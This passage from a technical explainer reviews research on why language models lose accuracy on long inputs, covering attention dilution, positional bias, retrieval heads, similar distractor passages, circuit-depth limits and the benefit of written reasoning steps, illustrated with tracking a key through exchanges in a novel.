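Perfect recitation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model recited in one run and solved the problem in another. *RecaLLM* (2026) describes a test in which a model looks up a value by its label, which is either given or is the answer to a maths problem the model must solve first. All the models retrieved the value much less reliably after solving a problem, at every input length, even though they got the maths right. A model that can recite chapter 17 on request may likewise fail to retrieve it while tracking the key.

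Du and colleagues' remedy is consistent with either explanation. They had the model copy out the evidence and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. Copying shortens the input the model reasons over, but it also means the model has already found the evidence before it starts reasoning.

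The larger commercial models tested with blank space mostly lost much less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and 1 on MMLU at 30,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on school maths. The Claude results are hard to use because two of the four rows in the published table are identical, and a third has a drop of 67.6 points on MMLU, far out of line with the other models.

### Less checking in longer inputs

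In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested newer reasoning models by placing long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad-level maths problems. The full problem came at the end of the input, so the models did not have to search for evidence.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy with Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens with Shakespeare |
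|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |

The models lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points, and all of them wrote less. They mentioned Shakespeare in their reasoning only to dismiss it. Rodionov and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen3-32B on easier problems. With filler, the model reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but the reasoning after that answer, where it would normally double-check, shrank by 36%. They also cut off the last 64 tokens of its reasoning and had it continue from there. It finished within 64 tokens 21% of the time without filler and 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler, although the reasoning up to the cut was identical.

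So models seem to do worse on long inputs partly, but not only, because they stop checking too early. When Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Olmo 3 7B, to keep its reasoning at the usual length, its accuracy on another set of maths problems still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% when 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before them. Telling Gemma to check everything again raised its score from 67.0% to 68.3% with the extracts in place and to 71.8% with them removed, so its checking was also less effective in a long input.

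Extra text doesn't always do noticeable harm. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested prompts containing many small items. Adding noise that lengthened the average item from 136 tokens to 326 barely changed the success rate when the number of items stayed the same. Those prompts were fairly short, though, so the result may not hold for inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

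### Longer names in the same graph

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper drop with GrAlgoBench, their set of graph problems, in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*. They built 50 graphs, each with 80 nodes and 200 connections, and lengthened only the names of the nodes, which took the input from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. The graphs and the correct steps stayed the same. On finding the three mutually connected nodes with the highest total weight, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to 22%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 68% to 10%.

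Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that length alone breaks the reasoning. But the model has to work with the names, unlike padding, so longer names make every step harder even though the number of steps stays the same. Each connection is written as two node names, so if the names make up most of the text, a name grows from roughly 8 tokens to 130. Comparing two names then means comparing 130 tokens, and writing down one candidate triangle takes about 400.

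On search problems over the benchmark's ordinary graphs, 35.3% of the errors that Zhang and colleagues labelled for Qwen3-32B were mistakes in carrying out a method, such as forgetting to update a value, and only 5.5% came from choosing the wrong method. More than 21% were misremembered parts of the graph. When the models could write and run code, GPT-5 mini went from 0% to 100% on finding the set of connections with the lowest total weight that joins all the nodes of the largest graphs. Evidently it could choose a suitable method but failed to carry it out without code over hundreds of connections.

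### Long chains in short texts

If chaining deductions is difficult in itself, models should fail on problems that need many steps even when the text is short. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests this with ProloNg, a set of 2,400 deductions written in the logic programming language Prolog. In one small example, Alice may use an office software system if she has approval and training. Approval requires, among other things, that someone has verified her, verification requires a background check, and the background check requires proof of identity. The model has to decide whether the final statement, here that Alice may use the system, follows from the rules and facts. Half of these statements do, so guessing gets 50%.

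In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim), all eight reasoning models did almost perfectly on shallow problems. Beyond depth 10, where the median program has only 2,500 tokens, most of them declined towards chance. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12 and ended near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 held up until depth 16 and still got 67% at depth 20, where the input has about 46,000 tokens. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, all the models eventually fail to beat chance, but GPT-5.5's 67% on 200 questions is clearly better than guessing. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest programs in about half a second.

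The failures were lopsided, with models increasingly answering that a statement did not follow, often claiming that a fact was missing when it was in the program. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable ones, but named the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

A proof of depth 22 is a tree rather than a chain of 22 steps, because most rules have several conditions and each condition has rules of its own. This makes the results less surprising. The median program at that depth has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts. Each program is used for one provable and one unprovable statement, so a single proof needs all the rules and about half the facts. If a model overlooked one fact in a thousand, it would get through 3,000 of them without a miss only 5% of the time, and a single miss is enough to make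 a provable statement look unprovable. Such misses alone could produce much of the lopsidedness.

Four of the eight models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) also stopped too early, like the models that solved maths problems placed after Shakespeare text. These four averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens of output at every depth, although the limit was 64,000. The rules and facts needed for one proof at depth 22 take up more than 31,000 tokens of the 62,000-token program, so the four models can't have written out the whole proof.

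Depth and length have a correlation of 0.97 in ProloNg. In a regression on the original results, length accounted for nearly all of the difficulty, but a regression can't reliably separate the effects of two variables that are so closely correlated. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore wrote 50 new programs and asked questions of several depths about each one. The table shows the average accuracy of four open-weight models.

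| Depth | Tokens in the original programs | Accuracy there (%) | Accuracy in the shared programs of about 2,600 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

At depth 0, the model only has to tell whether a certain fact is in the program. The longer program lowers the score by almost 14 points there, and going from depth 0 to depth 10 in the same programs lowers it by another 17. Length and reasoning depth therefore both matter, about equally in this test. The loss at depth 0 is surprisingly large for 2,600 tokens, but one of the four models is very small, and the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering. Deeper questions also require more of the program, so the 17-point drop includes the effect of greater evidence scope.

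*ProgramDistill* (2026) gives similar evidence from practical work, testing coding agents on repairs that build on one another in software derived from web applications. The average score of nine models falls from 83.4% at depth 1 to 23.1% at depth 8, while the typical prompt grows from 47,500 tokens to 107,500. Most of that growth happens by depth 4, but scores keep falling afterwards. Among runs with prompts of 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the score still drops by 58 points between depth 1 and depth 8.

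The comparison is imperfect because an agent's prompts grow as it works, and an agent that is doing badly probably produces more text. The runs with the longest prompts may therefore include many that went badly even on easy tasks, which may be why the drop among them is only 31.5 points. Still, a 58-point drop at similar lengths is far too large to attribute to length.

Length can also make a model fail at a short chain of reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, retrieved a statement from a fixed position perfectly in inputs of up to 28,000 tokens. On six-step variable tracking, which takes as many steps as the question about the key, its accuracy fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. The number of steps stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the drop. The model could have failed to find one of the several statements,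 which is harder than finding one in a known place, or failed to connect them.

### Sixty exchanges in a longer novel

For the novel with sixty exchanges and a million tokens, the extra exchanges would probably hurt performance more than the extra text. Current reasoning models usually lose a few points, and sometimes about ten, when irrelevant text surrounds a hard problem. Dependent steps have lowered their scores far more, even in texts of a few thousand tokens, although the tests with the largest losses also required more evidence or more work at each depth.

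If models struggle to find the evidence, it would be mostly because the exchanges look alike. The best models can locate a passage that a question describes, but "Who holds the key at the end?" doesn't describe any of the exchanges, and many of them may not involve the key. On real documents, length hurts performance more when the evidence is dispersed, which suggests the same difficulty.

A tester could measure the three causes directly on such a novel. The passage where the key is hidden and the sixty exchanges that move it would fit into about 3,700 tokens. If a model answers wrongly from those passages alone, it is failing at the chaining. If it succeeds there but fails when ordinary chapters without any tins separate the passages, the cause is length or distance. If it fails only after the tester puts back the exchanges that don't move the key, the model can't tell which passages matter.

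## Why can a model miss evidence that is in its input?

A model that overlooks the exchange in chapter 17 has still computed a key and a value for every token of that chapter. It misses the exchange because those values got too little attention weight in the layers where they mattered. The weight may have been spread over too many other tokens, the chapter may be at a distance that was rare in training, or the exchange's wording may match the query poorly.

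### Dilution

Attention weights add up to one, so each additional token takes some weight from the others. Call the match between a query and a key the score. If one relevant token scores higher by $d$ than $n-1$ other tokens, which all score the same, its weight is

$$w=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+n-1}$$

To get a weight of 0.9, a token needs a lead $d$ of about 9.1 among 1,000 tokens and about 16.0 among a million. With a lead of 9.1, its weight would be 0.08 in the 100,000-token novel and less than 0.01 among a million tokens.

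A model could make up for dilution, up to a point, by learning larger leads, since the required lead grows by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved that an ordinary transformer can't do this indefinitely. Its vocabulary is finite, so the vectors entering the first layer come from a finite set. The small networks inside the layers are continuous functions, which keep bounded inputs bounded, and attention only averages vectors, which keeps them bounded too. All scores therefore lie between two fixed numbers, $m$ and $M$, whatever the input length $n$. No token's weight can exceed $e^{M-m}/n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

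How soon this matters depends on $M-m$, the gap between the highest and lowest scores in an attention head (one of the attention calculations that run side by side in a layer). Veličković and colleagues measured this gap in Gemma 2B and 7B, two small Google models, on about 4,000 tokens of program code. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a gap of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can get more than 7% of the weight. But the largest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, and a token that led every other token by 32.7 would get 90% of the weight even among ten trillion tokens. The top token's lead over the next-highest score is smaller than the gap. Still, a few heads that concentrate their weight on a few tokens may be enough to find a passage, so the theorem alone doesn't explain failures at a million tokens.

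The more practical problem is that a model may learn to give relevant items higher attention scores than the rest, but by a margin that is large enough only for the input lengths in its training. Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

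*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in a complete language model, Gemma 3 4B. The model had to copy a string of zeros, and then a string of the same length that ended in a one. As the strings grew, its predictions for the two became more alike, and the probability of copying the second correctly fell sharply. Dilution is one possible reason. Another is that the model has to keep count of the zeros it has written, and Gemma counts badly.

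One remedy is to divide all scores by a number below one, called the temperature, which widens the gaps between them. Adjusting the temperature to how widely the head spread its weight raised the accuracy of the network that looked for the largest item from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items, but only from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. Widening the gaps also does harm when the wrong token has the highest score, because that token then gets even more weight.

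A more systematic version multiplies the scores by $s\ln n$, where $s$ is a constant. The relevant token's weight then becomes

$$w\approx\frac{1}{1+n^{\,1-sd}}$$

If $sd$ is greater than one, the weight no longer falls as the input gets longer. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, cites a theoretical result that scaling with $\log n$ is necessary to keep attention sharp.

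Sparse attention instead keeps only the $k$ best-matching tokens or blocks of text and gives the rest no weight, so the model can miss evidence if it selects the wrong ones. According to *DashAttention* (2026), some methods make this selection after combining the softmax weights of several heads, which means dilution affects the selection too.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues measured dilution in inputs of up to about a million tokens. They trained a small model, BlockSearch, on collections of 256 short documents, each with a random four-digit code. The model had to answer a question with the code of the right document. The table shows its results on questions from MS MARCO, a set of web searches. The last column is for a conventional retriever built on the same base model. This retriever compares the question with each document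 separately, with no softmax over the whole collection, so this kind of dilution can't affect it.

| Documents | Right document's share of the attention output in layer 19 | BlockSearch, right answers (%) | Conventional retriever, right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

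The conventional retriever also gets worse, because the larger collections contain many more documents that resemble the right one, so only the difference between the last two columns could be due to dilution. That difference is much larger on HotpotQA, another question set, where the conventional retriever still gets 79.5% right among 10,000 documents and BlockSearch gets 0.5%. When Gollapudi and colleagues passed only the 256 best-scoring documents to the later layers, BlockSearch rose to 78.5%, which is good evidence that competition from thousands of irrelevant documents caused the low score.

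Scaling the attention scores with $\log n$ raised BlockSearch from 0.2% to 17.8% on MS MARCO, although the right document still received only 1.9% of the attention in that layer. A model can evidently use a document that receives far less than 90% of its attention.

Training matters as well. MSA-4B, a larger model that combines sparse attention with training on long inputs, scored 75.5% on the largest HotpotQA collection. So dilution is a serious problem when the input is far longer than those the model was trained on, but developers can greatly reduce it.

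### Position and distance

"Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2023) found that models answered questions best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the input, and worst when it was in the middle.

Part of the advantage of early text follows from the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones. Suppose every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, the last of $n$ tokens holds an equal mix of the whole input. After two layers, it holds an average of averages. The first token is in all of those averages, but a token in the middle is in only half of them. The share of token $j$ is then about

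$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{n}{j}$$

In the novel, this gives a token near position 1,000, where the key is hidden, about 6.6 times as much influence as a token at the midpoint, and further layers increase the difference. Trained heads don't spread their attention evenly, but they start training with this bias towards the beginning.

The advantage of recent text comes partly from how models represent position. Most use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score between a query and a key depends on the angles between their corresponding arrows, so position affects it only through the distance between the two tokens. If a query and a key match well, most of their arrows line up at short distances. At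 long distances, the fast-turning arrows no longer line up, and their contributions partly cancel, which lowers the score.

A model has to learn from its training texts how to relate tokens at each distance. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that long distances are rare in those texts. A text of $L$ tokens contains $L-i$ pairs of tokens at distance $i$, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at distance 2,047. In SlimPajama, a public collection of training text, less than 20% of pairs were at least 1,024 tokens apart when the training window was 2,048 tokens, and less than 5% were at least 1,536 apart.

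Even if every text filled the window, those shares would be only 25% and about 6%, so most of the imbalance arises because a window contains fewer pairs of tokens that are far apart than pairs that are close together. Any training objective that used the same texts and windows would have the same imbalance. Training on much longer texts helps, because a distance of 50,000 tokens is far below the maximum in a million-token window.

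To test whether the rarity of a distance in training matters, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one with a window of 2,048 tokens and the other with a window of 4,096. They regularly measured the longest input in which each model could still find at least two of four hidden numbers. Both models reached 1,280 tokens after that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training text, although the model with the shorter window needed more text to do so.

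They then tested a method, STRING, that replaces the rarest distances in existing models with shorter, more common ones, without retraining. Llama 3.1 8B has a window of 128,000 tokens but did much worse at distances above 90,000. STRING makes it treat a distance of 90,000 as one of less than 50,000, which raised its score on a test with four hidden numbers from 66.0 to 95.2. The larger Llama 3.1 70B improved from 59.2 to 95.6 on RULER's variable tracing, but only from 39.8 to 50.0 on aggregation. Rare distances evidently caused most of the tracing errors, but they explain much less of the difficulty with aggregation.

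The problem is worse when the input is longer than the training window. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the slow-turning arrows then reach angles that never occurred in training, and the scores become erratic. Its method gives groups of neighbouring tokens the same position number when they are far from the current token, with groups just large enough to keep every distance within the range seen in training. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, this raised the average RULER accuracy of Qwen3-8B, which has a training window of about 32,000 tokens, from 73.1% to 86.7%.

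The best models seem to have largely overcome these biases in retrieval. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR score in the range up to a million tokens makes a large blind spot in the middle of the input unlikely. Distance may still matter for harder questions, since a small loss of accuracy on each lookup can add up over a long chain of lookups.

### Heads that fetch distant text

Models find distant information mainly through only some of their attention heads, called retrieval heads. These heads attend mostly to the relevant passage at the moment the model needs to reproduce it. Wu and colleagues, who identified them in 2024, found that models with these heads switched off failed to retrieve a fact hidden in the input and often made something up, so fluent writing doesn't show that a model has found its evidence. Switching off other heads at random did little harm.

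Many current models use hybrid attention, like the Gemma model in which only ten of 60 layers can attend to the whole window. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu et al., 2026) tested whether the other layers, which need less compute, also carry distant information. The hybrids in the study alternated full-attention layers with either local-attention layers or recurrent layers, which compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens made every hybrid much worse at predicting words that depend on distant text. Limiting the other layers in the same way changed little, even for recurrent layers, which normally have no fixed limit on how far back they can reach.

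A wide local window can even slow down the learning of long-range retrieval. Retrieval heads developed later with a window of 2,048 tokens than with one of 128 or 512. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the wide window already supplies most of what helps to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers are under less pressure to learn to look further back. Unlike dilution or rare distances, this mechanism involves next-token training. With enough training, though, the hybrid models ended up close to models that use full attention throughout, so the objective seems to delay long-range retrieval rather than prevent it.

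Qiao and colleagues also removed the position encoding from the full-attention layers of the hybrid with the smallest window. In their largest model, this raised accuracy on RULER's needle tasks from 65.9% to 82.3% at 16,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues mention that some open-weight models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2, already use such layers. But Qiao and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and much larger models may learn retrieval so well that these choices hardly matter.

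### When the question and the evidence share no words

NoLiMa, a 2025 needle-in-a-haystack test, hides one sentence about a character in a long text made from books, and the question describes the fact in different words. For example, the sentence could be "Dora lives beside the Uffizi" and the question "Which character has been to Florence?" The model has to know that the Uffizi is in Florence to recognise the sentence as relevant.

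The first results covered 12 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten of them scored less than half as high as they did on short inputs. GPT-4o was among the best, but its score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Small models still do very poorly when the evidence shares few words with the question. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering task, where questions usually share words with the passage, the same model's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Adjusting the rotary position encoding according to the question raised the NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but the model still lost about half its accuracy between the two lengths.

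These results are for models far behind the current best. Near-perfect MRCR scores don't settle whether newer models have solved the problem, because an MRCR request names the topic of the wanted text. GraphWalks also gives the exact name of the starting node. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) introduces a harder version of NoLiMa, with inputs of up to a million characters, in which the model must also cite the sentence it used. Some versions of this test add a second sentence that contradicts general knowledge, such as one placing the Uffizi in Oslo, to test whether the model answers from the text or from what it learned in training.

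The question about Ruth's key has the same difficulty, because the exchanges mention only tins. A model has to find in chapter 1 that the key is in a tin before it can identify the exchanges as relevant.

Irrelevant text can also attract attention because it resembles the evidence. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* describes detecting this noise by estimating how much each input token contributes to a prediction. Reducing the noise increased attention to the important tokens. Training based on this idea raised an open 8-billion-parameter model's score to 50.92, compared with 51.00 for GPT-4o. That is a useful gain for a small model, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how much noise still affects the best models.

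### Similar passages at a million tokens

A model can retrieve nearly perfectly from a million tokens and still do badly when many passages look relevant. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash on the MS MARCO questions, without any special training. It chose the right document 95.0% of the time from 500 documents, but only 16.2% of the time from 10,000. Since the conventional retriever also fell to 20.2%, most of this drop probably comes from the similar documents rather than dilution.

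The attention formula makes the difference clear. Suppose the relevant token leads $c$ similar ones by only $e$, and all the remaining tokens by $d$. Its weight is then

$$w=\frac{1}{1+c\,\exp(-e)+(n-1-c)\exp(-d)}$$

With a million tokens and a lead of $d=20$, the last term is only 0.002, so ordinary text has little effect. But if the novel has sixty exchanges that all match the query equally well, each can get at most 1.7% of the weight, however short the text between them is. To get a weight of 0.9, the right exchange would need a lead of about 6.3 over each of the other 59.

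On MRCR, the best models can produce such a lead when the request identifies the passage by its order, as in "the second poem about tapirs". In the novel, the passage that matters next depends on who has the key, so the model can form the right query only after it has done the previous update correctly. If that update wrongly places the key with Felix, the model will attend to Felix's next exchange. Its attention will have worked correctly for that query, but an outside observer would see only that the model missed the right chapter.

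Dilution and distance also don't easily explain why reasoning models fail at deep deductions in programs of only 2,500 tokens. At that length, a token whose attention score is about 10 higher than the others' gets an attention weight of 0.9, and all the distances are common in training. The programs contain many similar rules and facts, so a model could still confuse them. But even with perfect attention, it would have to combine the facts in the right order, and each pass through its layers allows only a limited number of steps.

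## Why do written steps and repeated reading help?

A model that finds every exchange in the novel still has to work through them in order. Its number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can do in one pass, but each new pass can start from what the model has already written.

### Six updates in one pass

Suppose a model has to answer "Who holds the key at the end?" with a single name and no written steps. In the most direct method, the vector at each exchange gets the current holder's name from the vector at the previous exchange. The vector at chapter 8 can't get "Owen" from chapter 3 until an earlier layer has computed it there, so this method needs a separate layer for each exchange.

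| Layer | Position in the text | Reads from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every exchange | Its own sentence | Which two people exchange tins |
| 2 | Chapter 3 | Chapter 1 | Owen |
| 3 | Chapter 8 | Chapter 3 | Dora |
| 4 | Chapter 12 | Chapter 8 | Felix |
| 5 | Chapter 14 | Chapter 12 | Felix |
| 6 | Chapter 17 | Chapter 14 | Ruth |
| 7 | Chapter 23 | Chapter 17 | Hugh |
| 8 | Chapter 28 | Chapter 23 | Dora |
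| 9 | Chapter 29 | Chapter 28 | Dora |
| 10 | The question | Chapter 29 | Dora |

The exchanges in chapters 14 and 29 leave the key where it is, but they still take a layer each because their effect depends on who has the key. Nine of the ten layers connect different parts of the text. The Gemma model with 60 layers has only ten that can attend to the whole window, so this method would have barely enough layers for the novel and too few for sixty exchanges.

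A quicker method combines exchanges before working out where the key is. Together, the exchanges in chapters 3 and 8 move Ruth's tin to Dora, Owen's to Ruth and Dora's to Owen, whichever tin contains the key. Combining neighbouring exchanges, then pairs of pairs, and so on, reduces eight exchanges to a single rule in three rounds, and sixty exchanges in six. A model could therefore track the key through even the longer novel with a modest number of layers, if training happened to produce this method.

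### What fixed depth rules out

With enough exchanges, even the quicker method needs more layers than the model has. To find out whether any other method could work, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines TC⁰ as the class of problems that circuits of some constant depth can solve at every input length, with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs.

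Several researchers have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering immediately, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by small, constant-depth circuits with majority gates. They assume that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each layer with such a circuit, using majority gates for the averaging in attention, and a constant number of these circuits together still has constant depth. Running the same layers a fixed number of extra times, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does, doesn't change this limit.

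Tracking the key through any number of exchanges means composing permutations of five tins. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this problem is widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. With only four characters, a constant-depth method exists, which suggests that the boundary has little to do with what readers find hard. The conjecture was still unproved in August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta listed a much weaker statement as open: that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

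The conjecture isn't needed if precision stays fixed, as it does in real models, which use 16- or 32-bit numbers. Li and colleagues proved that such transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, the smaller class without majority gates. Composing permutations of five things is known to lie outside that class. But all these results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't settle whether a given model with 60 layers can handle 60 exchanges.

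Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, used a different argument that gives numbers, though only for a single layer. A prompt lists the mothers of $n$ people and the professions of $n$ women, then asks for the profession of John's mother. In the proof, Grace knows the mothers, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier, who must answer, knows only that the question is about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other, so Faye doesn't know which profession he will need. She therefore has to send the whole list, which takes $n\log_2 n$ bits if there are $n$ possible professions.

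An attention layer gives her far less room. Each head's output is one weighted sum divided by another, and Faye's part of the text contributes only $d$ numbers to the first and one to the second. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, that makes $H(d+1)p$ bits. If this is less than $n\log_2 n$, the layer must sometimes be wrong, with a probability of at least

$$\frac{n\log_2 n-H(d+1)p}{3\,n\log_2 n}$$

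For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit starts to apply at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the layer would be wrong at least 17% of the time. Adding a second layer avoids the limit, because the first layer can add the name of John's mother to the vector at "John", and the second can use it to match the right sentence. The proof therefore doesn't apply to real models, but it shows why a chain of lookups needs several layers even when attention works perfectly.

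Peng and colleagues have a result for any fixed number of layers, which depends on another unproved conjecture, L ≠ NL. A transformer's answer can be computed with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the conjecture is true, that is too little memory to decide reliably, for all large graphs, whether one node can be reached from another. Under a weaker assumption, it is also too little to decide whether a set of rules like "if A and B, then C" can be satisfied, a problem closely related to the ProloNg deductions. This limit doesn't affect the question about the key, which anyone can answer by going through the exchanges and remembering one name.

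### What written steps add

When a model writes "after chapter 3, Owen has the key", the name "Owen" enters the bottom layer on the next pass, so every layer can use a result that took the full stack of layers to compute. To write the next line, the model only has to find the next exchange that involves Owen and read the other name. Tracking sixty exchanges takes sixty such lines, but each line is no harder to write than it would be with six exchanges.

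Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much power different numbers of written steps add for an input of $n$ tokens:

- With a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, a transformer gains little and still can't solve the graph problem above if L ≠ NL.
- With a number proportional to $n$, it can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. This includes the question about the key, for which five states are enough, one per character.
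- With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

Their construction writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. To read the machine's tape at a given position, the transformer uses attention to look up the last time the machine was there. Li and colleagues similarly proved that transformers with fixed precision can compute any circuit with $T$ gates in $T$ written steps.

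These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised attention that divides all its weight equally among the best matches, so dilution never occurs. The number of steps can also be impractical. In their method for graph connectivity, it grows with the square of the input length, so an input of a million tokens would take on the order of a trillion steps.

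One proof of the benefit needs no conjecture even when precision grows with length. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), Chen, Peng and Wu consider a chain of $L$ lookups in which each table is much larger than the last. A small transformer with $L+1$ layers can follow the chain, and so can a single layer that writes $L$ steps, but a model with $L$ layers and no written steps can't unless it is very wide. "Very wide" depends on the length of the input, and the proof applies only when

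$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

For two layers with the same 32 heads as above, the input would have to be longer than $10^{1200}$ tokens. The theorem shows that depth and written steps matter in principle, but it can't explain any observed failure.

Experiments with small models show the effect at ordinary sizes. Li and colleagues trained transformers on permutation composition, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, three tasks thought to be inherently serial. The models needed many layers or failed altogether without written steps, but succeeded with them once the number of layers passed a small threshold.

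### How many steps can a model do without writing?

The simplest case is a two-hop question, such as where someone's spouse was born. In 2024, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models on invented facts, so that the combined answer couldn't have appeared in the training data. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing the middle step, although they sometimes could when one of the facts had been learned in pretraining. The facts in that test are stored in the model's parameters, whereas those in a long-context question are in the input, where attention can reach them directly.

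*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how long a chain of facts a model can follow without writing out intermediate steps when all the facts are in the input. The input describes a graph in which several branches of equal length start from one node. One branch might run from S through D and E to F. Given S as the start and F as the target, the model must immediately name D, the first node on the right branch. All branches look alike near the start, so the model has to work back from F to E to D. Training rewarded only the final answer, and each model trained on branches of a single length.

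| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

A depth counts as reached if the model does detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. Even by this generous measure, scale added very little depth. It helped much more with breadth. Qwen2.5-7B easily handled ten branches of length three, which the small transformer couldn't do. Input length wasn't the obstacle, since models failed on graphs with only 13 nodes when the branches were six nodes long.

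The number of layers doesn't explain these limits. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help, and in earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues, small transformers learned to do at least 15 steps in one pass when their training mixed short and long problems. Models seem to have trouble discovering the method when they get no credit until the whole chain is right. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models that had learned the method on shorter problems could extend it to as many as eight steps. When they failed on longer problems, they often chose a later node on the right branch instead of the first one, as if they had stopped working back too soon. This mistake made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors.

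Once the models could write out the path, they solved twenty-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. So for current models, the practical limit on reasoning without written steps is far below anything the circuit theorems require. A question that involves tracking six updates is already close to that limit, even when the evidence isn't spread over a novel.

### Written steps also help with finding things

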